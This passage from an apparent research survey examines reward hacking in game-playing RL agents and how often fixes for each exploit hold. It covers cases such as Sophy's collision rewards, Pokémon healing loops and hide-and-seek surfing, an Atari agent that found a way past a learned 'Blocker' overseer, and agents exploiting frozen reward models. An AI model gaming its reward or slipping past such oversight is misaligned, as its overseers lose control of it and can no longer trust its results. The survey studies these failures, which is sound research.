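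To encourage overtaking, Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on any car up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. If they had rewarded only gains, the agent could have overtaken a car, dropped back 10 metres and overtaken it again, earning the same reward each time. They therefore made the penalty for each metre lost equal to the reward for each metre gained, and they write that this left no loop that earned a net reward. They do not report seeing an agent use such a loop, so this was a precaution.

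The passing reward is close to potential-based shaping. Let L be the agent's lead over another car in metres, which is negative when the agent is behind, and let L′ be its lead one step later. Potential-based shaping would pay γL′ − L, which leaves the best policy unchanged. While the other car is within range, the passing reward before weighting is

L′ − L = (γL′ − L) + (1 − γ)L′

With Wurman and colleagues' γ of 0.9896, the last term adds about 0.01 to the reward per metre of lead at every step, so the agent is rewarded just for being in front. With potential-based shaping, if following was the best policy before, it would have remained the best.

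The agent could also gain ground by cutting corners. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* describes a car going faster by ignoring the track limits, though the game would give it a 28-second penalty for this. Wurman and colleagues gave no reward for progress made off the track and added a penalty for leaving it. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans 24-hour track, they doubled that penalty in the difficult first and final chicanes and gave no reward for passing there. They do not say whether they had seen agents cut these corners to overtake.

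Collisions were harder to handle, because racing rules allow some contact and human stewards decide who is at fault. Wurman and colleagues first tried to judge blame automatically and penalise the agent accordingly. When they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. Wurman and colleagues do not explain why, but it may be because the agent received little or no penalty for a collision whenever the formula blamed the other driver. For the final races, they penalised the agent for every collision, regardless of fault, and added larger penalties for collisions that were probably unacceptable.

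At Sarthe, raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid. The higher penalty had made ordinary racing, with its occasional contact, worth less than staying out of the way, so the agent was not exploiting a loophole. Wurman and colleagues then added a penalty only for particular collisions, such as hitting a car from behind on a straight.

In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost to a team of four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70. In October, the Sophy team won the rematch by 104 to 52. Sophy had become a strong driver that people could race against, but it still broke the rules at times. In the Sarthe race, the Sophy team received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

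The improvement between the two events came only partly from the reward, because Wurman and colleagues also enlarged the neural network, improved the training and changed the practice opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, even with the collision penalties. A human committee also reviewed statistics and videos of many saved versions of the agent and chose which ones to race, so it could reject a badly behaved version without changing the reward.

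Even this detailed account leaves out most of the intermediate attempts. Wurman and colleagues tried "many variations" of the reward to find an agent that test drivers would accept at the crowded start of the Sarthe race, but did not report how many they tried or what was wrong with each. They eventually used one version of Sophy for the first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one for the rest. In the race, the leading Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place before recovering to win.

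### Pokémon Red: rewards for exploring, levelling up and healing

Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, has no running score, so researchers have to invent a reward. The player explores a large map, catches creatures, trains them to fight, and defeats a series of gym leaders.

Peter Whidden described several versions of his reward in a 2023 video. He first rewarded the agent for seeing screens that differed from earlier ones. The agent lingered near its starting town, where moving water and grass kept changing the picture. He raised the amount of change required for a reward, and the agent travelled further. It also tended to run from battles, so he later added a reward based on the combined level of its team.

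The agent once put a creature into storage at a Pokémon Center, a building where players can also heal their team. This lowered the team's combined level, so the agent lost a large amount of reward and then avoided Pokémon Centers. Whidden changed the reward so that a fall in the combined level no longer counted against the agent.

Lingering by the water was an exploit, and the first fix stopped it. Avoiding Pokémon Centers was not a successive exploit, because it resulted from a reward that Whidden had added for another reason and it deprived the agent of healing it needed. His last change risked creating an exploit if it rewarded every rise in the total without penalizing falls, because the agent could then earn rewards by repeatedly storing and retrieving the same creature. Rewarding only new record totals would prevent this.

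Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, report a loop of this kind. Their team included Whidden, and their agents earned 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle, and 0.005 for each new square of the map. They also rewarded levels and healing. When a creature regained health, the agent received

2.5 × (health gained ÷ maximum health)

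The agent lost no points when a creature lost health. If a creature lost half its health and then recovered it, the agent earned 1.25 points, the same as for visiting 250 new squares.

Agents that started with a creature called Bulbasaur used this loop most heavily. In a cave called Mt. Moon, they fought wild Zubats, which drain health from their opponents to heal themselves. Bulbasaur can drain health too, so the battles were nearly endless and kept producing healing rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agents visited a Pokémon Center and earned another healing reward. These agents averaged 399 heals per game, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle. None of the Bulbasaur agents reached Cerulean City, on the other side of the cave. In other versions of the experiment, some agents instead fought near their home town and had the player's mother heal the team.

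Pleines and colleagues also trained agents without the healing reward. They ran these experiments as parallel comparisons rather than successive fixes, but the results show what removing the reward, the simplest fix, would do. In the table, the first figure in each pair is with the healing reward and the second is without it. Bill's quest is a short series of tasks that opens the way to the next city.

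| Starting creature or setting | Reached Cerulean City | Beat the second gym leader | Completed Bill's quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 85% → 91% | 27% → 7% | 11% → 0% |
| Squirtle, with fast text and no battle animations | 93% → 73% | 33% → 12% | 19% → 0% |
| Charmander | 53% → 88% | 2% → 0% | 17% → 0% |
| Bulbasaur | 0% → 26% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Agent chooses its own | 75% → 45% | 29% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

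Without the healing reward, more agents reached Cerulean City in three settings and fewer did in the other two. Fewer agents beat the gym leader or completed the quest in every setting where some had done so with it. The agents also almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers. A player whose whole team faints restarts at the last Center visited, so these agents had to walk back from their home town after each defeat. Pleines and colleagues do not report a new exploit. They trained only five agents in each setting, and the results varied widely, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

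Subtracting reward for lost health, as Wurman and colleagues did for lost ground, would have been a less drastic fix. Losing and regaining health would then have cancelled out, while healing would still have earned a reward. However, the agents might have become more reluctant to fight, and none of the published comparisons tested this.

The reward for new squares also needed to be about the right size. Agents trained without this reward visited an average of 35 squares and completed none of the milestones. With ten times the usual reward, agents explored almost constantly, avoided battles and menus to save time, and beat the first gym leader in only 4% of games. The level reward was less useful than expected, since the agents trained without it completed more milestones than any others. Pleines and colleagues warn that refining the reward to reach later parts of the game risks introducing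 new vulnerabilities.

Agents in these experiments that could choose their first creature consistently took Charmander because it was one or two steps closer than the others, even though it is a poor choice against the first gym leader. This resulted from how future rewards were discounted, not from a loophole. Choosing a creature earned a reward at once, while beating the gym leader took more than 3,000 steps on average. Pleines and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.997, so a reward 3,000 steps away counts for only about 0.01% of its value.

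*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) covers the opening of the game, up to the first battle against a rival. It describes agents that repeat the same actions, keep opening menus or wander aimlessly, and it adds several layers of checks against this behaviour. Some of this behaviour may not be an exploit, because an agent that keeps opening menus without earning any reward has simply failed to learn. Mudireddy and Patibandla also combined the checks with a new reward for intermediate goals, so measuring the effect of each check would take a separate comparison.

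### Hide-and-seek: opponents and researchers

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents developed the six stages of strategy in response to their opponents, but Baker and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the play area to stop hiders from running away. An agent received a reward of −10 if it went too far outside an 18-metre square, while a hider could earn only 1 point per step by staying out of sight. According to OpenAI's post about the project, hiders had learned to run away only in rare cases, so many runs would probably have avoided the exploit without the penalty. Baker and colleagues also found that hiders sometimes ran away with boxes when the play areas varied less from game to game, so greater variety may have helped prevent the exploit too.

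The boundary could have contributed indirectly to surfing, because hiders could take the ramps only as far as the edge of the play area, where seekers could still reach them. If hiders could have taken the ramps much further away, seekers might never have learned to surf on them. This is a guess, as Baker and colleagues did not compare play areas with and without a boundary.

Baker and colleagues left surfing in place, although a rule letting agents push only against the ground would have stopped it. They had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, and the two further strategies surprised them.

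The hiders' defence was less effective than such a rule would have been. Surfing still worked whenever they missed a box, so they had to lock all the boxes during the preparation phase, the first 40% of each game, and teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' average reward continued to fall even after they had learned to lock the boxes.

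OpenAI's post lists two more exploits of the simulated physics. Hiders learned to force ramps out of the play area, and seekers learned to run a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. OpenAI reported no fix for either.

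## Experiments that measured what a fix did

OpenAI could have measured the effect of a rule against surfing by training some hide-and-seek agents with the rule and others without it. The projects described so far rarely ran such comparisons. A few other studies have compared training with and without a fix, or counted how many revised rewards were still flawed. Their tasks are small, and most are video games.

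### Adding randomness to a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate a game, then trained an agent inside the imitation. In the game, Take Cover, which is based on the shooter Doom, the agent has to avoid fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

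Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Together they formed a playable copy of the game. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a small controller's 1,088 parameters to make it survive as long as possible in the copy. Dharna and colleagues note that learned copies can run faster than many ordinary simulators.

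In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never shot at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. The real game doesn't allow this. The copy had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reached, and the controller could steer into them. The controller also received the second network's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to the game engine's memory.

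Their fix was to make the copy more random. The second network gives a probability to each of several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice among them is. A common method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of shooting. At τ = 1 the monster shoots 10% of the time, and at τ = 1.3 about 16% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it shoots about once in 3.5 billion tries.

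Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The figures after ± show the spread between games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
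| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the copy and slightly worse than random play in the real game. Measuring the fix from these temperatures exaggerates its benefit. At τ = 0.1 the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, so the controller needs no exploit to avoid fireballs. A fairer baseline is τ = 1, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.15 increased the score in the real game by 26%.

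Randomness helps because this kind of exploit works only if the copy responds exactly as the controller needs. If putting out a fireball takes 20 steps and each step goes as needed with probability 0.99, the exploit works 82% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, it works only 12% of the time. Dodging is less fragile because the agent can react to a fireball that moves unexpectedly. Added randomness therefore reduces the reward from many delicate exploits, including ones nobody has noticed. It would not stop an exploit that tolerates randomness, such as standing in a corner where the copy never sends fireballs at any temperature.

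A higher temperature also makes the copy of the game harder. At τ = 1.3, the controller's real score fell to 753, barely enough to solve the task, although it played more consistently. With still more randomness, the agent may learn nothing. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best temperature, because scores in the copy fell as the temperature rose. The table has one result for each temperature, so part of the difference between temperatures 1 and 1.15 may be luck in training.

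The score in the real game also served as a check for new exploits, since any serious one would have lowered it. Ha and Schmidhuber report no second exploit after they raised the temperature. A later paper on the same experiment, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), repeats the finding that agents that do well at higher temperatures generally do better in the normal game.

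For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed putting the trained agent into the real game, recording what happens, and retraining the copy on the recordings. This should correct the copy's errors in the situations the agent had exploited. One round of training was enough for their tasks, so they did not measure how well retraining works.

### Blocking forbidden actions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues blocked certain actions by the agent instead of changing the games. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a forbidden outcome, the person substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of the agent's training.

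In Pong, the agent's paddle was not allowed near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was not allowed to lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused the forbidden outcome more than 10,000 times in each game. With the Blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders never caused the forbidden outcome and still learned to play well.

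Road Runner was harder because agents can gain points there by dying at the right moment. They then repeat part of the first level, where they earn more than on the unfamiliar second level. In Pong, entering the forbidden zone earns nothing, so training doesn't encourage the agent to find a way past the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues also tested the Pong Blocker on an agent that had been rewarded for entering the zone in earlier training, and the Blocker stopped every attempt. This was a weaker test than one in which the agent still gained by getting through.

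An early version of the Road Runner Blocker seemed to work at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. In videos, the agent moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and stayed there until its pursuer, the Coyote, killed it. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked so different from its training examples. In preliminary experiments, an agent had already found other positions that an even earlier Blocker did not recognise.

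Saunders and colleagues call this an alternative version of the old exploit. The agent still earned the extra points by dying and repeating the level, and only its way past the Blocker was new. Whether this counts as a successive exploit therefore depends on whether exploits are classified by the source of the reward or by how they get past the fix.

The death rate had also jumped a few times before 16 million frames, but the agent's reward was lower at those times. Saunders and colleagues concluded that these jumps were Blocker failures that did not benefit the agent. Few of the case reports include this simple comparison of an unwanted behaviour with the reward.

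Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. They do not report whether any of the remaining deaths earned extra points, so it is unclear whether the second fix ended the exploit.

For comparison, they trained other agents with a penalty for the forbidden outcome but without a Blocker to prevent it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so causing the outcome could never be worthwhile. The agents still never completely stopped causing it.

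In Pong, agents entered the zone again because of forgetting. Once an agent avoids the zone, it gets no more examples of the penalty, so further training can overwrite what it has learned. To test this explanation, Saunders and colleagues turned off learning in an agent that had mastered the game. Its attempts to enter the zone fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. When the agent always took its most probable action, turning off learning reduced them from 0.079 to zero. An unwanted behaviour can therefore return after a fix even when it no longer earns reward, and a researcher might mistake this for a loophole.

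The human labour in Pong was the time per observation, times the number of observations per forbidden attempt, times the number of attempts the Blocker needed as examples:

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

After an agent has learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 contains an attempt to enter it, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. The corner exploit in Road Runner had the same problem, because it appeared long after the person had stopped watching. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the human limit, watching 16 million frames would take more than 18 days nonstop.

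### Revising a reward by hand

Most of the researchers in the case reports changed the score and tried again, rather than blocking actions or adding randomness. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how often this leaves a flawed reward. In a survey of 24 RL practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people with RL training, most of them PhD students, as each spent an hour on the same task.

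The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

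On average, each participant tried 4.1 different rewards. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the true goal. For 16 of the 30 participants (53%), the two policies performed differently in at least one arrangement of food and water. Of the submitted rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were closest together, in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were furthest apart.

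One participant's reward gave 1 point per step when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. An agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty earns about 0.45 per step. If the food is 3 steps away, an agent that walks there to eat and returns to drink earns about 0.62 per step. If the food is 9 steps away, that agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives and earns only about 0.38 per step, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

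The same participant commented during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go". Participants could miss such a flaw in trial runs, because the program placed the food and water at random each time they trained an agent. If every arrangement was equally likely, someone who trained four agents had a 20% chance of never seeing the food and water in opposite corners.

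Booth and colleagues attribute most of these flaws to the way participants thought about reward. 83% ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers accordingly, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up its rewards over time. 97% rewarded something besides the goal, although the available algorithms could learn the task without it. Potential-based shaping would have been safe, but it depends on the change from one state to the next, which can't be represented by assigning one number to each state.

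Some participants also replaced a better reward with a worse one. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangements. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With the same algorithm, one participant's earlier reward led to a score of 138,092 and the submitted one to 1,031.

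This can happen because a participant judges a reward by how well one algorithm learns from it. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed with them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. A revised reward that works in one project may therefore fail under different training settings, even on the same task.

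The 53% is not a failure rate for individual fixes. Booth and colleagues do not report how many first attempts were flawed or how many revisions corrected a flaw. The participants had an hour and were competing for a bonus based on how well their agents performed. A professional with several weeks might do better, though the task would probably be harder too. But unlike the published anecdotes, this result includes everyone who took part, whether or not their outcome was amusing.

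### Feedback that continues during training

People can also correct a reward while the agent is still learning from it. In the method that produced the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp, people compare clips of the agent's behavior, and a network called the reward model is trained on their comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested what happens when the comparisons stop.

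The experiments used nine Atari games, and in the main version each agent began by imitating recordings of an expert player. After every 100,000 steps, the system selected pairs of 1.7-second clips from the agent's play, an annotator chose the better clip in each pair, and the system updated the reward model with these choices. A full run had 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons, which a person could make in about nine hours. In most runs, the annotator was a program that used the game's real score, which the agent never saw.

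Ibarz and colleagues then froze the final reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This model had learned from all 6,800 comparisons, so the new agent should have had an easier task. But it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the model's predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

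The frozen model had learned from clips of an earlier agent's play. A new agent can find other behaviour for which the model predicts too much reward, and nobody corrects the model. With continued feedback, once the agent uses an exploit often, clips of it appear in the comparisons and the reward model learns to give it less reward.

Ibarz and colleagues think that poor timing also made some models exploitable. For example, a model might reward an agent for standing near a key as well as for picking it up, and the agent could then earn more by staying next to the key.

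Continued feedback did not prevent every exploit from starting. In some runs the real score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the comparisons were wrong. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, but they did not count the temporary drops or establish whether each involved a different exploit, so their results don't show how often an individual correction worked.

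Even with continued feedback, some agents did not play as intended. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to return to the surface. The comparison program applied a small penalty when a game ended, but the agent could more than offset it by staying underwater and shooting more enemies. The agent scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the real score.

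Replacing the comparison program with people caused further problems in some games. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about the agent hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, which the real score does not penalize, and the agent became passive. More comparisons by people with the same preferences would not have fixed either problem.

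In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method for repairing written rewards that were already known to be flawed. They used four simulated tasks: choosing lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient, controlling self-driving cars as they join a highway, and watering tomatoes on a small grid. In the highway task, the flawed reward is average speed, and the cars maximise it by blocking the entrance so that nobody can join and slow the traffic. On the tomato grid, the agent can go to a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

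As in most of the Atari runs, a program compared the agents' behaviour using the true reward. Each round of repair used 361 comparisons in the highway and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Over three runs per task, the method matched or beat all the alternatives and always did better than its reference policy. In the highway task, its lead over the alternatives was not statistically significant.

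One alternative discarded the written reward and learned a new one entirely from comparisons. On the tomato grid, this led to a different exploit. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had learned that visiting more tomatoes was better, so it rewarded every visit, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The agent therefore stayed at a single tomato. With more comparisons, its performance repeatedly fell and recovered.

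Another alternative corrected the written reward but compared the agent's own runs only with each other. Almost all of these runs followed the old exploit and headed for the sprinkler, which limited what the system could learn about other behavior. The better runs passed more tomatoes on the way, so the reward for those tomatoes went up. Later agents therefore kept to the same part of the grid and did not improve.

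Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also kept their repaired rewards fixed and trained agents on them for longer, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done with frozen models. In the highway and pandemic tasks, the agents did as well as before or better. In the insulin task, the repair had worked for the shorter training, but with longer training the agents' performance eventually got worse. The study does not describe what these agents did, so it is unclear whether they had found a new exploit.

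In three of the four tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started each new agent as a copy of the reference policy. In the tomato task, agents that started this way did not exploit the flawed reward at all, so the researchers had to start them from random networks. Starting from the reference policy would therefore have fixed this exploit without any change to the reward.

### Fixes for one exploit and fixes for a whole class

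None of these studies tested both a narrow fix and a broad fix against the same exploit, so comparing the two kinds of fix requires combining results from different tasks.

The Road Runner Blocker is the clearest example of a fix that was narrower than its designers wanted. They intended it to prevent every death on the first level, but it could recognise only deaths that resembled its examples. Correcting the labels made it much better, but it still did not prevent every death. The 2026 experiments on grading rubrics also fixed one exploit at a time, and most of the first fixes still allowed another exploit, although those experiments used a dedicated adversary to search for one.

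The experiment by Ibarz and colleagues is the best evidence for a broad fix, because it compares training with and without continued feedback in the same nine games. Agents exploited the frozen reward model in three of the games, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation of the models that kept learning. But continued feedback is a long series of narrow fixes, since each comparison mainly affects behaviour like that in the two clips being compared. The system updated the reward model about 500 times per run, while participants in the study by Booth and colleagues tried about four rewards each. The result is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's argument about nearby exploits, if the corrections arrive faster than the agent can benefit from each new exploit.

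Added randomness makes a whole group of delicate exploits less reliable before anyone has seen them. In Take Cover, the added randomness improved the real score at one setting and reduced it at a higher setting. It also makes every game somewhat less realistic, including games in which no exploit would have appeared.

None of these experiments measured the effect of correcting the physics. Case reports on Sims's more accurate integration method and the repair to NERO's game engine suggest that such corrections work well. Avida's lineage tracking was a similarly broad fix. A controlled test would train several agents in a faulty simulator, give half of them a penalty for the exploit and the other half a corrected simulator, then compare their behavior. Retraining the learned copy of Take Cover, as Ha and Schmidhuber proposed, could have been such a test.

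The broad fixes also benefited from access to the real game or its true score, which many researchers lack. Ha and Schmidhuber could test each temperature in the real game, and in most of the experiments with continued feedback, a program made the comparisons using the true score. In Pong and Breakout, people made the comparisons instead, and their feedback gave the agent an incentive to drop the ball.

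## How often fixes worked, and how far the record can be trusted

Few researchers have run controlled tests of fixes, so any estimate of how often fixes work must also rely on case reports. Two collections have done the most to spread these reports, but their compilers were looking for surprising behaviour and did not count fixes.

### Two collections of stories

Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, the study of evolution inside computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so people with first-hand knowledge could check the text. Co-authorship also gave researchers a reason to send in a good story, and those whose first fix worked had little to submit.

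Only part of the collection is about exploits. Lehman and colleagues sort the anecdotes into four groups, and almost all the exploits are in two of them, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging. Those two groups have 11 of the paper's 27 story headings. The other stories are about welcome surprises or resemblances to biology. In one of these, researchers who wanted a wide variety of gaits for a six-legged robot searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought it was impossible to walk without any foot touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

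Victoria Krakovna, the first author of *Specification gaming*, keeps the other collection, a public spreadsheet. She started it in April 2018 with 30 examples, many of them from older lists. Anyone can submit an entry through an online form, and she decides whether it is a clear hack or just a poor or surprising solution. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, each with a short description, a source and usually a credit for whoever supplied it. One entry quotes a tweet by someone who connected a neural network to their Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded speed and penalised hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back. Like most of the entries, this one describes nothing that happened after the exploit.

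Only three of the 62 entries contain any sign of a fix, and the Avida entry is the only one in which a second exploit clearly follows the fix. In another, a programmer named Schumacher was making a game that simulates evolution and had to remove a strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. In the third, on hide-and-seek, a fix is only implied by the remark that some hiders ran away when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

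Fuller accounts describe fixes for at least a dozen of the other 59, including Sims's falling creatures, NERO's wall-climbers and the learned copy of Take Cover. The entry on carbon atoms leaves out both the physicists' patch and the second failure. The entry on Krčah's flipping pole leaves out the tower that came before it, so a reader can't tell that the pole appeared after a fix.

These omissions matter because people use the list in arguments about fixes. Someone who hears about a single exploit often replies that the researcher could just close that loophole, and a list of fifty or more is a natural answer. The list is good evidence that loopholes are hard to foresee, since researchers missed each one even though it looks obvious in hindsight. But it does little to show that closing loopholes one at a time fails, because the entries come mostly from different tasks. A list with one loophole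 from each of fifty tasks would look the same if every first fix had worked.

### Counting the outcomes

The collection by Lehman and colleagues has nine cases with a reported fix, counting GenProg as one case and Sims's swimmers and jumpers together as another. Seven ended in the intended behaviour. The paper states this for GenProg, the food-and-poison task, Avida, NERO, and Sims's swimmers and jumpers, and implies it for Sims's walkers and the soft robots. In the other two, the physicists abandoned the carbon search, and nobody has reported what followed Krčah's flipping pole. Three cases (Avida, carbon and Krčah) included a successive exploit.

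The table below extends the count to every case described so far. No published source contains this count, so its rules need stating:

- A case qualifies if a source describes a particular change that somebody made in response to an exploit during ordinary work. This excludes studies that started from a known flaw to test a repair method, side-by-side comparisons of different rewards, and the grading of language models' answers.
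- Each task with its own score is a separate case, so Sims's swimmers and jumpers now count as two.
- Exploits count as different if they use different mechanisms.
- The outcome is the last one that anyone reported. "Intended behaviour" means that a source states or clearly implies that later searches did what the researcher wanted.

| Case | Different exploits reported | Last reported outcome | Kind of source |
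|---|---|---|---|
| Avida, keeping replication rates level | 2 | Intended behaviour | Recollection, about 17 years later |
| Telling food from poison | 1 | Intended behaviour | Recollection, about 3 years after the paper |
| GenProg, nullhttpd | 1 | Intended behaviour | Developer's slides |
| GenProg, sorting | 1 | Intended behaviour | Developer's slides and recollection |
| Sims, walking | 1 | Intended behaviour | 1994 paper and recollection |
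| Sims, swimming | 1 or more | Intended behaviour | 1994 paper and recollection |
| Sims, jumping | 1 or more | Intended behaviour | 1994 paper and recollection |
| Soft robots | 1 | Intended behaviour | Recollection, with archived robots |
| NERO, walking around walls | 1 | Intended behaviour | Recollection, about 13 years after release |
| Gran Turismo, collisions | 1 | Intended behaviour, with some fouls | Research paper |
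| Pokémon Red, exploring | 1 | Intended behaviour | Researcher's video |
| Take Cover, learned copy | 1 | Intended behaviour | Research paper with measurements |
| Krčah, jumping | 2 | Another exploit | Recollection, about 10 years later |
| Hide-and-seek | 2 or more | Another exploit | Research paper |
| Carbon structures | 2 | Project abandoned | Recollection, no publication cited |
| Taylor and Massey, one-push swimmers | 1 | Old exploit survived in many runs | Paper soon after the work |
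| Taylor and Massey, exploding creatures | 1 | Unclear | Paper soon after the work |
| Sims, contest for a cube | 1 | Unclear | 1994 paper |
| Road Runner | 1 or 2 | Unclear | Research paper with measurements |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Several, found together | Not reported | Company statement |
| Suffocating creatures | 1 | Not reported | Developer's blog, through Krakovna's list |
| StarCraft II battles | 1 | Not reported | Later collection |
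| Simulated grasping hand | 1 | Not reported | OpenAI's own account |

Twelve of the 23 cases ended in the intended behaviour. Four (Avida, carbon, Krčah and hide-and-seek) included a successive exploit. Hide-and-seek may not belong in that group, because the opposing team's moves probably contributed more to surfing than the researchers' fix did. Road Runner would be a fifth if dying in a corner counts as a new exploit.

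In seven cases the outcome is unclear or unreported. Of the other 16, 12 (75%) ended in the intended behaviour. If we count fixes instead of cases, and treat changes made together as one fix, 12 of 17 (71%) worked, because Avida then contributes one failure and one success. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since the accounts of Sims's swimmers and jumpers don't give the number of patches.

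Different coding rules would change these figures only a little. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle and Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking arm both showed an exploit and later did the task, but it is unclear exactly what fixed them. Lehman and colleagues also give a general assurance that GenProg's deleted files and sleeping programs ended well. Including these four cases would raise the share to 16 of 20, or 80%. Leaving out Sims's swimmers and jumpers would lower it to 10 of 14, or 71%, and could be justified because "eventually" is vague. Eurisko would be hard to code under any rules, since the 1982 rule changes are poorly documented and the organisers and Lenat wanted different things.

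Every version of the count draws on the same accounts, so the stability of these percentages is not a reason to trust them. Eight of the 12 successes rest at least partly on the 2018 collection. Only the Take Cover account reports performance on the real task both with and without the fix. In the other cases, a researcher judged from the later behaviour that the fix had worked.

### Why a share of stories is not a rate

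Suppose researchers make 100 fixes, of which 90 lead directly to the intended behaviour and ten lead to a second exploit. A second exploit makes a better story, so people publish half of those cases but only one in 20 of the others. That produces 5 published cases with a second exploit and 4.5 without one. A reader who counted them would conclude that about half of all fixes lead to another exploit, when the true figure is one in ten.

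The same calculation works backwards, and it is easiest with odds. The odds of a second exploit among the stories equal the true odds multiplied by how much likelier people are to tell such a story:

odds among stories = true odds × relative chance of telling

Three of the nine cases from Lehman and colleagues had a successive exploit, which is 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. If people are equally likely to report cases with and without a second exploit, the true share is also 33%. If they are ten times likelier to report cases with one, the true odds are 1 to 20, or about 5%. If they are only half as likely to report them, perhaps because such projects more often end badly, the true share is 50%. Nobody has measured how much likelier people are to report one kind than the other, so the nine cases are compatible with all of these figures.

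Readers' interest seems to affect what gets collected. In the comments on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about Krakovna's list, one reader calls the examples "great (and terrifying)" and picks the agent that put out fireballs in Take Cover as a favourite. According to another comment, the recent attention had brought in new submissions. The length of the list therefore depends on publicity as well as on the number of exploits.

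Even if the nine cases were a random sample, they would be too few to estimate precisely the share with a successive exploit. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%.

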